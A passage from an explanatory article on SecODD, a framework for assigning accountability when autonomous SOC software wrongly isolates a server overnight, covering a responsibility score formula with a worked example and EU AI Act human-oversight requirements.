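Under SecODD, if the software wrongly isolates a server overnight, the organisation that let it act unattended is the first to be held accountable. That organisation is responsible for the boundaries, the logs and installing updates. The vendor is responsible for any unsafe model or playbook it supplied, and a cloud provider for any records it failed to deliver. An analyst who was asleep at the time made no decision about the server, and would be at fault only for neglecting a duty such as answering an on-call page.

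Kang and colleagues express the organisation's share of responsibility as a score:

L = αB + β(1 − P_int) + γM

B is 1 if the action was outside the boundaries and 0 otherwise. M is 1 if the organisation seriously failed one of the seven conditions and 0 otherwise. The organisation's policy sets the three weights. Suppose they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the migration mistake involves no such failure. With the earlier intervention probabilities, the score is 0.52 on Tuesday afternoon and 0.74 on Saturday night. The same mistake counts more heavily against the organisation when its own arrangements left almost nobody able to intervene. The score is a guide for investigators and doesn't determine damages.

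The AI Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. An analyst who is on duty but has no permission to reconnect the server would not meet that standard.

Who pays for the lost business depends on contracts and liability law. Meeting SecODD's conditions gives no legal immunity, though the records could help an organisation show that it was careful. Before allowing any unattended action, a SOC should record who approved it, what evidence they had and when they will review the approval. An investigator can then question the person who decided that the software could isolate the server at night, rather than whoever found it offline in the morning.
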